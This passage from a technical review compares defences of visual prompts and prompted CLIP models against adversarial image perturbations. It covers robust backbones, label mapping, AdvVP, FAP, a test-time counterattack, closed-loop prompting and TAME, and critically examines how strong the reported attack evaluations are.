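The learned mapping performs far better than the others in every column. Iterative mapping performs slightly better than frequency-based mapping under ordinary training but worse under adversarial training, possibly because the prompt then has to adapt to a changing mapping and a changing attack at the same time.

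Padding does poorly on CIFAR-10 because the backbone has to recognise an object in a 32-pixel image that fills only 2% of the frame. The gap between padding and resizing is smaller on datasets that Zhou and colleagues prepared at 128 pixels, where the image fills a third of the frame. On Flowers102, with a learned mapping and adversarial training, robust accuracy was 37.16% for padding and 39.93% for resizing.

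Padding does have one advantage, because the attacker can change only the picture and not the pattern around it. This may be why, with a random mapping and ordinary training, padding was much more robust than resizing (19.55% to 4.00%). A random mapping might require the prompt to make the backbone classify every cat as a paper towel. A full-size image of a cat is strong evidence against that label, so the prompt may produce it by only a narrow margin, and a small perturbation could change the result.

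### Prompt Boundary Loosening

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Prompting*, also found that prompts inherit robustness, but with a much larger loss of clean accuracy. With a ResNet-18 and iterative mapping, switching to a robust backbone cut clean accuracy from 25.08% to 11.60% on CIFAR-100, from 52.86% to 17.47% on GTSRB and from 29.03% to 18.88% on Flowers102.

Prompts learned on standard backbones resembled random noise, while those learned on robust ones contained recognisable textures and shapes. Earlier research had found that the gradients used to train a pixel prompt follow visible features more closely in robust networks.

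Li and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the more complicated decision boundaries of robust networks, which the prompt can't change. Their remedy, Prompt Boundary Loosening, merges ImageNet classes before the label mapping:

1. The frozen backbone gives its usual 1,000 scores, $v_1$ to $v_{1000}$.
2. The method divides the scores into blocks of $T$ classes and keeps only the highest score in each block.
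3. The label mapping assigns each new class to a block instead of a single ImageNet class.
4. Prompt training then proceeds as usual.

The score of block $i$ is

$$I_i = \max\big(v_{(i-1)T+1},\, \dots,\, v_{iT}\big)$$

The paper's formula makes $T$ the number of blocks instead of the number of classes in each block, which must be a mistake. *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, sets $T$ to 3 for Flowers102. Three blocks would be too few for 102 kinds of flower, but blocks of three classes leave about 333 outputs. The earlier version also sets $T$ to 5 for the 196 classes of Stanford Cars, which is the largest block size that leaves enough outputs.

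Suppose a backbone has six classes, and the new task is to tell forests from rivers in satellite images. Without merging, "forest" maps to class 1 and "river" to class 5. With merging, "forest" maps to classes 1 to 3 and "river" to classes 4 to 6.

| Image | Scores 1 to 3 | Scores 4 to 6 | Without merging | With merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 1.1, 0.2 | 2.0 to 1.1: forest | 2.0 to 1.1: forest |
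| Another forest | 0.6, 1.9, 0.2 | 0.3, 1.1, 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.1: river | 1.9 to 1.1: forest |
| River | 0.3, 0.2, 1.6 | 0.4, 1.2, 0.1 | 0.3 to 1.2: river | 1.6 to 1.2: forest |

Merging corrects the prediction for the second image, because the backbone's evidence for a forest no longer has to fall on one particular class. It also introduces an error on the third image, which prompt training would have to correct.

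If a perturbation can change each of the 1,000 scores by at most $c$, it can change the highest score in a block by at most $c$ too, so merging doesn't make the scores easier to attack. Robustness may still fall if the gap between the two leading blocks is narrower than the gap between two single classes.

#### Gains in accuracy and robustness

Li and colleagues attacked the models with single-step FGSM but do not state the perturbation budget. Their "adversarial accuracy" is the share of initially correct answers that remain correct under attack. Multiplying it by clean accuracy gives robust accuracy in the usual sense. The table shows this product for the robust ResNet-18 with iterative mapping, and each cell gives the figure without merging, then with it.

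| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 18.88% → 22.82% | 40.65% → 44.66% | 7.7% → 10.2% |
| DTD (textures) | 15.96% → 18.79% | 41.11% → 44.03% | 6.6% → 8.3% |
| SVHN | 34.47% → 35.44% | 61.67% → 65.85% | 21.3% → 23.3% |
| GTSRB | 17.47% → 20.24% | 68.96% → 67.92% | 12.0% → 13.7% |
| EuroSAT | 59.20% → 61.83% | 41.21% → 42.13% | 24.4% → 26.0% |
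| OxfordPets | 16.60% → 23.00% | 32.84% → 35.55% | 5.5% → 8.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.60% → 12.81% | 65.34% → 68.99% | 7.6% → 8.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 1.90% → 2.29% | 20.26% → 25.00% | 0.4% → 0.6% |

Merging raised clean accuracy in 62 of the 64 combinations of dataset, backbone and mapping, and raised the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack in 47. Robust accuracy rose in 60, because the higher clean accuracy usually made up for any drop in that share.

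The share of correct answers that survive an attack can be misleading without the clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 without merging, this share was higher with random mapping (75.07%) than with iterative mapping (65.34%). But the randomly mapped model classified only 3.53% of clean images correctly, so its robust accuracy was just 2.7%.

The gains are consistent but small, and the merged models remain far less accurate than models with standard backbones. Merging also raised clean accuracy on standard backbones in 16 of 18 tests, so it probably works by making the label mapping less strict rather than by solving a problem specific to robust networks.

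### Comparing the two studies

Both groups used the same robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, so their results are roughly comparable. All the prompts in the table had ordinary training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Study and design | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, iterative | 11.60%, 7.6% | 17.47%, 12.0% |
| Li and colleagues, iterative with merging | 12.81%, 8.8% | 20.24%, 13.7% |
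| Zhou and colleagues, padding, iterative | 8.96%, 5.42% | 10.30%, 7.17% |
| Zhou and colleagues, padding, learned | 34.24%, 18.37% | 29.01%, 12.70% |
| Zhou and colleagues, resizing, learned | 67.75%, 21.91% | 78.33%, 16.32% |

With iterative mapping, the two studies report fairly similar shares of correct predictions that stay correct under attack (65% and 60% on CIFAR-100, 69% and 70% on GTSRB), although their attacks differ. On CIFAR-100, a learned mapping improved both accuracies far more than merging did.

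The sharp drop in clean accuracy that Li and colleagues found also seems to come largely from the prompt design. On CIFAR-100, Zhou and colleagues found that using the robust ResNet-18 lowered clean accuracy from 20.41% to 8.96% with padding and iterative mapping, but only from 68.33% to 67.75% with resizing and a learned mapping. On GTSRB, clean accuracy still fell from 89.31% to 78.33% with resizing and a learned mapping.

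The papers disagree about adversarial training of the prompt. Li and colleagues call the extra computation "intolerable", because adversarial training took about six times as long and did not always help. On a robust ResNet-50 without merging, it raised robust accuracy on Flowers102 from 6.1% to 8.6% but lowered it on OxfordPets from 10.5% to 9.2%. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the mapping was part of the problem. On OxfordPets with the robust XCiT-S12, adversarial training barely changed robust accuracy with padding and iterative mapping (30.82% before, 30.85% after), but raised it from 38.07% to 47.14% with resizing and a learned mapping.

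### Stronger attacks

Inherited robustness falls quickly once the attack exceeds the budget used to train the backbone. On CIFAR-10, using a robust ResNet-18 with resizing and a learned mapping, an ordinary prompt had 35.20% robust accuracy at 4/255 but only 5.37% at 8/255. Adversarially training the prompt at 8/255 raised robust accuracy at that budget to 31.34%, with 73.43% clean accuracy.

Neither group tested a harmful border or a patch like the one from X-Transfer, which defeated two adversarially trained CLIP encoders.

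The gains seem to persist under AutoAttack, which Zhou and colleagues ran on a robust ViT with resizing, a learned mapping and an adversarially trained prompt.

| Dataset | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 71.69% | 44.08% | 40.89% |
| OxfordPets | 83.04% | 49.33% | 48.42% |
| SUN397 | 67.17% | 26.03% | 30.02% |
| Food101 | 50.34% | 23.15% | 19.26% |

AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 1 to 4 points more than PGD on three of the datasets, but it cut ADAPT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half. The SUN397 result is suspect because AutoAttack lowered accuracy less than PGD did.

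### The theoretical bound

Zhou and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error rate of a prompted model under attack. For a given backbone $f$, prompt and label mapping, it has the form

$$R_T(f) \;\le\; R^{\rho}_S(f) + d(S,T) + R^{\rho}_T(f^*) + \lambda$$

$R_T(f)$ is the prompted model's error rate under attack on the new dataset $T$. $R^{\rho}_S(f)$ is the backbone's error under attack on its original dataset $S$, where a correct answer that wins by less than a margin $\rho$ counts as partly wrong. The term $d(S,T)$ measures how differently the two datasets respond to attack by comparing how much networks of the same family disagree on each. The last two terms concern $f^*$, the network in that family that is most robust on $S$. $R^{\rho}_T(f^*)$ is its error on $T$ with the same prompt and mapping, and $\lambda$ is its error on $S$.

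The proof assumes the same perturbation budget on both datasets. It also concerns error over the full distributions of images, so it doesn't cover overfitting to a limited training set.

The measured results show the bound is very loose. The standard XCiT-S12 gets every attacked ImageNet image wrong, so the first term alone is 100% and the bound is uninformative. Yet the same backbone kept 44.39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the prompt was adversarially trained. For the robust XCiT-S12, the first term is at least 60%, while the best prompted model's measured error on CIFAR-10 was 43%.

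Zhou and colleagues say the bound validates their findings. It identifies plausible influences, including the backbone's robustness and the difference between datasets. But lowering the upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the error, and the proof doesn't show that adversarial training reduces $d(S,T)$.

### The price of robustness

On CIFAR-100, an ordinary prompt on the standard XCiT-S12 correctly classifies about 77.3% of clean images and 0.8% of attacked images. Using the robust backbone and adversarially training the prompt lowers clean accuracy to about 72.9% but raises accuracy under attack to about 38%.

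Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a share $q$ of the images carries a perturbation, the two models have the same overall accuracy when

$$77.28(1-q) + 0.78q = 72.88(1-q) + 37.99q$$

which gives $q \approx 10.6\%$. The robust model is more accurate overall if attacks are more common than that. A user who considers errors under attack more harmful than ordinary ones would accept the trade at a lower rate.

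Without a robust backbone, the user can still train the prompt adversarially, but clean accuracy falls much more. On the standard XCiT-S12, the resulting prompt gives 529 correct answers on clean images and 246 under attack. The break-even share rises to 50.6%, so adversarial training improves overall accuracy only if attackers perturb more than half of the images.

Adversarially training the prompt on a standard backbone works even worse with larger photographs. On OxfordPets, it cut clean accuracy from 87.63% to 35.97% and left only 4.00% robust accuracy. On the robust backbone, the same training gave 86.55% clean accuracy and 47.14% robust accuracy. The exception was road signs, where the standard backbone lost less than a point of clean accuracy and reached 42.66% under attack. For most other tasks, a user whose chosen backbone has no robust version would do better to switch to one that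 does, or to adversarially train the backbone itself.

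## Defending prompted CLIP models across datasets

The studies of robust backbones trained a new prompt and label mapping for every dataset, so they could not test whether one robust prompt works on several datasets. This is easy to test with CLIP, because switching from flowers to cars only requires replacing the list of class names. The newest defences report about 50% robust accuracy on datasets they were not trained on. However, the attackers in those tests either ignored the defence or had to work against its random image crops, which weaken ordinary attacks.

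### The zero-shot test

In the usual test, the defender trains on ImageNet, freezes all parameters, and measures clean and robust accuracy on other datasets. Most papers use the same 11 datasets: ImageNet, Caltech101 (objects), OxfordPets, Flowers102, Food101, Stanford Cars, FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models), SUN397 (scenes), UCF101 (actions), DTD (textures) and EuroSAT (satellite images).

Two related tests measure less of a defence's ability to transfer. In few-shot training, the defender trains on up to 16 images per class from each dataset, so the defence doesn't have to transfer between datasets. In base-to-new testing, the defender trains on some of a dataset's classes and tests on the rest.

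The perturbation budget is usually 1/255, a quarter of the 4/255 used for the robust backbones, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

### AdvVP

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2023) proposes two defences for CLIP. TeCoA fine-tunes the image encoder. The other, called AdvVP in later tables, keeps the encoder frozen and trains an adversarial visual prompt, meaning one that defends against attacks. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes AdvVP as adversarial training without a separate loss for clean images. The loss compares the embedding of the attacked image with those of fixed descriptions such as "a photo of a beagle". The attack takes the prompt into account, which avoids the gradient obfuscation that made some earlier token prompts look robust.

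The original prompt had 241,920 values: 153,600 in its 200 tokens and 88,320 in a border 40 pixels wide. After training on all of ImageNet, it averaged 46.58% clean accuracy on the other datasets and 25.21% robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. Training took 49.9 days on one A40 GPU.

A smaller AdvVP prompt, trained on 16 images per ImageNet class, had only 12.97% robust accuracy. Later comparisons use few-shot versions like this one, so their AdvVP figures understate the original method's robustness.

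### Few-shot adversarial prompt learning

Zhou and colleagues give three reasons why image-side prompts alone are not enough. The prompts need a lot of data and many tokens. The fixed descriptions contain no information about the perturbation, so they do little to help the prompt correct it. And AdvVP trains only on attacked images, which can make the model worse at classifying clean ones.

The few-shot results fit this account. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists AdvVP's clean accuracy after training on 16 images per class as 1.07% on Food101 and 0.97% on UCF101. Both datasets have 101 classes, so these accuracies are no better than random guessing. Some of AdvVP's low averages therefore come from training runs that failed completely, not from prompts that learned a little robustness.

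The method that Zhou and colleagues propose, FAP, learns prompts for both encoders. It puts two tokens into each of the first nine layers on the image side and derives the text tokens from them. With $p$ and $p'$ for the predicted probabilities on the clean and attacked image, and $z$ and $z'$ for the two image embeddings, the loss is

$$\ell(p,y) + \lambda\,\big(1+\cos(z,z')\big)\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\,p')$$

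As in TRADES, the KL divergence penalises predictions that change under attack. The middle factor lowers the loss when the embeddings of the clean and attacked images move apart. Without it, training can lower the loss by making the perturbations too small for the model to learn from. With it, the model can distinguish clean from attacked images, while the text prompts learn to give both the same label. In base-to-new testing, adding the factor raised robust accuracy from 37.70% to 39.15% on the training classes and from 21.18% to 23.65% on the new ones.

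FAP's main advantage is that it needs little data and training time. With 16 images per ImageNet class and 0.71 days of training, it averaged 48.18% clean and 25.06% robust accuracy on the other datasets, about the same as the original AdvVP achieved after seven weeks of training.

FAP's robustness transferred to new classes less well than its clean accuracy suggests. In the main base-to-new results, FAP had 38.05% robust accuracy on the training classes but 21.86% on the new ones. Two simpler methods that also learned text prompts had 20.25% and 21.61% on the new classes, so FAP's lead over them is smaller than the variation between its training runs (2.57 points).

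### The test-time counterattack

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, defend CLIP without any training or prompt learning. They noticed that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one, and call this false stability. They argue this happens because PGD has already pushed the image far in the direction the encoder is most sensitive to, and random noise has almost no component in that direction.

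For an image $x$ with embedding $f(x)$ and random noise $n$, they measure

$$\tau = \frac{\lVert f(x+n)-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

If the embedding has length 10 and the noise moves it by 3, $\tau$ is 0.3. If the noise moves it by only 1, $\tau$ is 0.1 and the image looks suspicious. The defence works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and compute $\tau$.
2. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
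3. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from where it started, within 4/255.
4. Average the initial noise and the two later perturbations, with most of the weight (87%) on the last, and classify the result.

The counterattack has no target. It relies on the attacked embedding being in such a bad place that moving away usually helps.

Across 16 datasets, the defence raised average robust accuracy from 2.70% to 39.17% under ten steps of PGD at 1/255 and lowered average clean accuracy from 61.51% to 59.75%. Clean accuracy dropped much more on ImageNet, where it was 59.34% with random noise alone but 49.39% with the full defence, so the threshold must have misclassified many clean images as attacked. At 4/255, average robust accuracy was 20.63%, even with five counterattack steps.

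The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but not that the user would counterattack, so the scores measure how well the defence works against attacks aimed at undefended CLIP. Such attacks are fragile even without a counterattack. Averaging CLIP's predictions over nine flipped and cropped versions of each image gave 33.28% robust accuracy and beat the counterattack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10.

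An attacker who knew about the defence could include the counterattack in the gradient calculation. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can get around test-time defences, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues found for older ones. Their 39.17% is therefore best read as a loose upper bound on accuracy against such an attacker.

### Closed-loop bidirectional prompting

Closed-loop prompting, which Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, uses the text to adjust the image embedding and the image to adjust the text. Both encoders stay frozen. Two small networks, called adapters, translate between them:

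1. The text encoder embeds "a photo of a ..." for every class. These embeddings are the anchor, a fixed starting point.
2. The first adapter turns the anchor into prompt tokens for the image encoder, which then embeds the image.
3. The second adapter turns that image embedding into a shift of the learned words in the text prompt. The class names stay the same. The text encoder now produces class embeddings adjusted to this particular image.
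4. The first adapter makes new image prompts from the adjusted text, and the image encoder embeds the image again.
5. The model compares the new image embedding with the adjusted class embeddings to get a score for each class.
6. It repeats all of this on 32 randomly altered views of the image and averages the scores, giving less weight to views whose embeddings disagree with the others.

Liu and colleagues trained the adapters and learned words on ImageNet images attacked with two steps of PGD at 1/255.

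Their measurements suggest that the loop matters little. On DTD, one round raised accuracy under attack from 38.5% to 54.5%, but the image embedding was already within about two millionths of its final position before that round began. Nearly all of the gain must so come from the adjusted text, and the second set of image prompts has almost no effect. In a separate test on DTD, running the two adapters once in sequence gave 56.68% accuracy under attack, compared with 57.57% for the loop.

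The random views matter far more. At 4/255, a model trained on DTD kept 10.26% robust accuracy with one view, 19.44% with two and 47.21% with four. Using 32 views made no further difference.

### The May 2026 comparison

Liu and colleagues compared the defences on ten datasets, leaving out UCF101, against a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255. The table gives robust accuracy for five of the methods, with plain CLIP's clean accuracy in the first column. The last row averages the nine datasets other than ImageNet, whereas the paper's averages include ImageNet.

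| Dataset | CLIP, clean | CLIP | AdvVP | FAP | Counterattack | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.69% | 1.15% | 13.62% | 22.33% | 38.41% | 58.42% |
| Caltech101 | 85.66% | 14.67% | 51.32% | 66.13% | 65.78% | 86.94% |
| OxfordPets | 87.44% | 1.04% | 22.95% | 43.85% | 57.87% | 81.68% |
| Flowers102 | 65.46% | 1.14% | 20.42% | 26.84% | 39.14% | 55.42% |
| Aircraft | 20.10% | 0.00% | 1.65% | 1.92% | 13.77% | 15.18% |
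| Stanford Cars | 52.02% | 0.02% | 2.98% | 10.57% | 33.01% | 48.97% |
| SUN397 | 58.50% | 1.14% | 14.11% | 22.08% | 41.52% | 57.06% |
| Food101 | 83.88% | 0.70% | 11.51% | 18.61% | 57.84% | 66.12% |
| EuroSAT | 42.59% | 0.03% | 2.37% | 10.79% | 12.19% | 18.96% |
| DTD | 40.64% | 2.98% | 15.31% | 16.49% | 27.32% | 38.95% |
| Nine others | 59.59% | 2.41% | 15.85% | 24.14% | 38.72% | 52.14% |

AdvVP, FAP and closed-loop prompting all trained on ImageNet, so only the other nine datasets test their transfer. The counterattack involved no training, so every dataset is unseen. Plain CLIP's clean accuracy is almost the same on ImageNet as on the other nine (59.69% and 59.59%), so the two are fairly similar in difficulty. Closed-loop prompting's robust accuracy was 6 points lower on the unseen datasets than on ImageNet.

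Clean accuracy shows the effect of training more clearly. Liu and colleagues report that closed-loop prompting raised average clean accuracy by 0.39 points over plain CLIP, and conclude that making the model robust this way does not reduce clean accuracy. But accuracy rose by 6.27 points on ImageNet and fell by an average of 0.26 points across the other nine datasets, with a drop of 15.73 points on EuroSAT.

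The comparison mixes attackers with different knowledge. Liu and colleagues say their own attacker knows the whole defence, but their figures for the counterattack are identical to those of Xing and colleagues, whose attacker did not know about it. The comparison also includes TeCoA and other fine-tuned encoders, which kept between 14% and 21% robust accuracy on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues state that these encoders were trained on ImageNet, but the figures again match those of Xing and colleagues, who used TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset of 200 classes. TeCoA had 48.64% robust accuracy on TinyImageNet but averaged 26.54% on 16 other datasets. Much of its robustness was therefore specific to the training data.

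### Attacks that allow for random views

Closed-loop prompting classifies different random views each time it processes an image, which makes it hard to attack even for someone who knows how it works. Suppose that brightening one pixel changes the loss by −1 on one set of views and by +2, +2 and +1 on three others. An attacker who samples only the first set will darken the pixel, although brightening it would raise the loss on the other three. The standard way for attackers to address this is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over several random samples before each step.

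Liu and colleagues ran this attack on two datasets. The table compares the results with their main results, both for models trained on ImageNet and for few-shot models, which were trained on 16 images per class of the test dataset. All attacks had a budget of 1/255. Attacks on the ImageNet models used ten PGD steps in the main results and 100 in the new test, while attacks on the few-shot models used 100 in both.

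| Defence and attack | Caltech101, ImageNet training | DTD, ImageNet training | Caltech101, few-shot | DTD, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop, main results | 86.94% | 38.95% | 92.01% | 57.57% |
| Closed loop, one sample per step | 79.55% | 34.28% | 68.64% | 22.93% |
| Closed loop, four samples per step | 73.14% | 28.72% | 60.37% | 19.28% |
| FAP, main results | 66.13% | 16.49% | 67.33% | 31.33% |

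The few-shot model lost two-thirds of its reported robustness on DTD against the strongest attack, and it fell below FAP on both datasets. FAP uses no random views, so ordinary PGD is a fairer test of it. The model trained on ImageNet stayed ahead of FAP, but Liu and colleagues tried at most four samples, and increasing the number from one to four still lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

Even with one sample, the attack cut few-shot accuracy on DTD from 57.57% to 22.93%, which is puzzling because it should be close to ordinary PGD on the full defence. The attack behind the main results may have been weaker than described, for instance because it used the same random views at every step.

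Restarting PGD from new random points also helped the attacker. Eight attempts lowered robust accuracy from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD and from 85.2% to 54.9% on OxfordPets. Mądry and colleagues had found that restarts made little difference to a model with reliable gradients.

Liu and colleagues argue that the gains do not come from gradient obfuscation, because closed-loop prompting still beat R-TPT, another test-time defence, under the same attack. The lead was only 2 to 3 points on the few-shot models. R-TPT also relies on random views, so the comparison can't rule out obfuscation. Their AutoAttack test can't either, because it left out the two attacks that are not versions of PGD, including Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

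### TAME

*TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from May, retunes its prompts for every image it classifies. It builds on the same group's earlier method, TAPT, which retunes a single prompt. TAME has five sets of prompts, called experts, and a small network, called a router, that determines how to mix them.

Preparation takes place on ImageNet. The defender trains the experts on attacked images, then records the mean and variance of the image encoder's outputs at each layer, once with adversarially trained prompts and once with ordinary ones. For each test image, TAME then does the following:

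1. It makes 255 random crops and flips, adds the original, and keeps the 10% of views with the most confident predictions.
2. The router looks at the image and mixes the experts into one prompt.
3. One gradient step updates the experts and the router. It makes the average prediction over the selected views more confident and moves the encoder's layer statistics towards the recorded ones. A further penalty keeps the experts different from each other and stops the router from relying on only one.
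4. The model classifies the image with the updated prompt, then resets the prompt before the next image.

When Wang and colleagues removed the reset and let the changes accumulate over all the test images, robust accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.70% to 0.14%.

Most of the robustness comes from matching the recorded statistics. On ImageNet, matching them without the confidence objective gave 57.63% robust accuracy, compared with 30.46% for the confidence objective without the statistics. Because the statistics come from ImageNet, results on that dataset should be read separately from the others. The next table shows robust accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/16 at 1/255. The averages for the ten unseen datasets are calculated from the overall averages in the paper.

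| Method | ImageNet, PGD | Ten unseen, PGD | ImageNet, AutoAttack | Ten unseen, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAP | 23.2% | 22.0% | 15.8% | 16.2% |
| TAPT | 50.0% | 47.9% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| TAME | 61.7% | 50.5% | 60.8% | 53.4% |

The five experts helped mainly on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack, TAME beat TAPT by nearly 6 points there but was no better on the unseen datasets.

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights and perturbs the image before TAME starts to adapt. They report no attack that takes gradients through the adaptation, so TAME's scores have the same limitation as the counterattack's. The AutoAttack results are another reason for caution. AutoAttack should do at least as much damage as PGD, and it did against FAP, but TAME and TAPT had higher average accuracy on the unseen datasets under AutoAttack than under PGD. Its perturbations may fit the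 unadapted model so closely that changing the prompt disrupts them.

TAME's average robust accuracy fell from 51.6% at a perturbation budget of 1/255 to 18.3% at 4/255. With four gradient steps instead of one, accuracy at 4/255 was 28.8%.

### Datasets that stay hard

Aircraft, EuroSAT and DTD have the lowest robust accuracy in the May 2026 comparison, and TAME does worst on the same three, partly because plain CLIP classifies them poorly even without an attack. The table compares FAP trained on ImageNet with FAP trained on 16 images per class of each dataset, which helps to separate the effect of this low baseline accuracy from a failure to transfer. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, as reported by Liu and colleagues.

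| Dataset | FAP trained on ImageNet | FAP trained on the dataset itself |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 10.71%, 1.92% | 23.50%, 7.97% |
| DTD | 30.56%, 16.49% | 55.17%, 31.33% |
| EuroSAT | 18.80%, 10.79% | 81.70%, 39.73% |

On EuroSAT, the problem is mostly transfer. A few images per class are enough to learn the task, but a prompt trained on ImageNet leaves robust accuracy at about 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. It also lowers clean accuracy to less than half of plain CLIP's 42.59%, so training on everyday photographs seems to damage CLIP's existing ability to classify satellite images. On Aircraft, even training on the dataset itself barely raises clean accuracy above plain CLIP's 20.10%, so a defence has few correct predictions to protect unless the model has better features for telling similar aircraft apart.

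These results all cover faint perturbations. Liu and colleagues leave patches to future work, although X-Transfer's patch had already worked against TeCoA, one of the encoders they compare.
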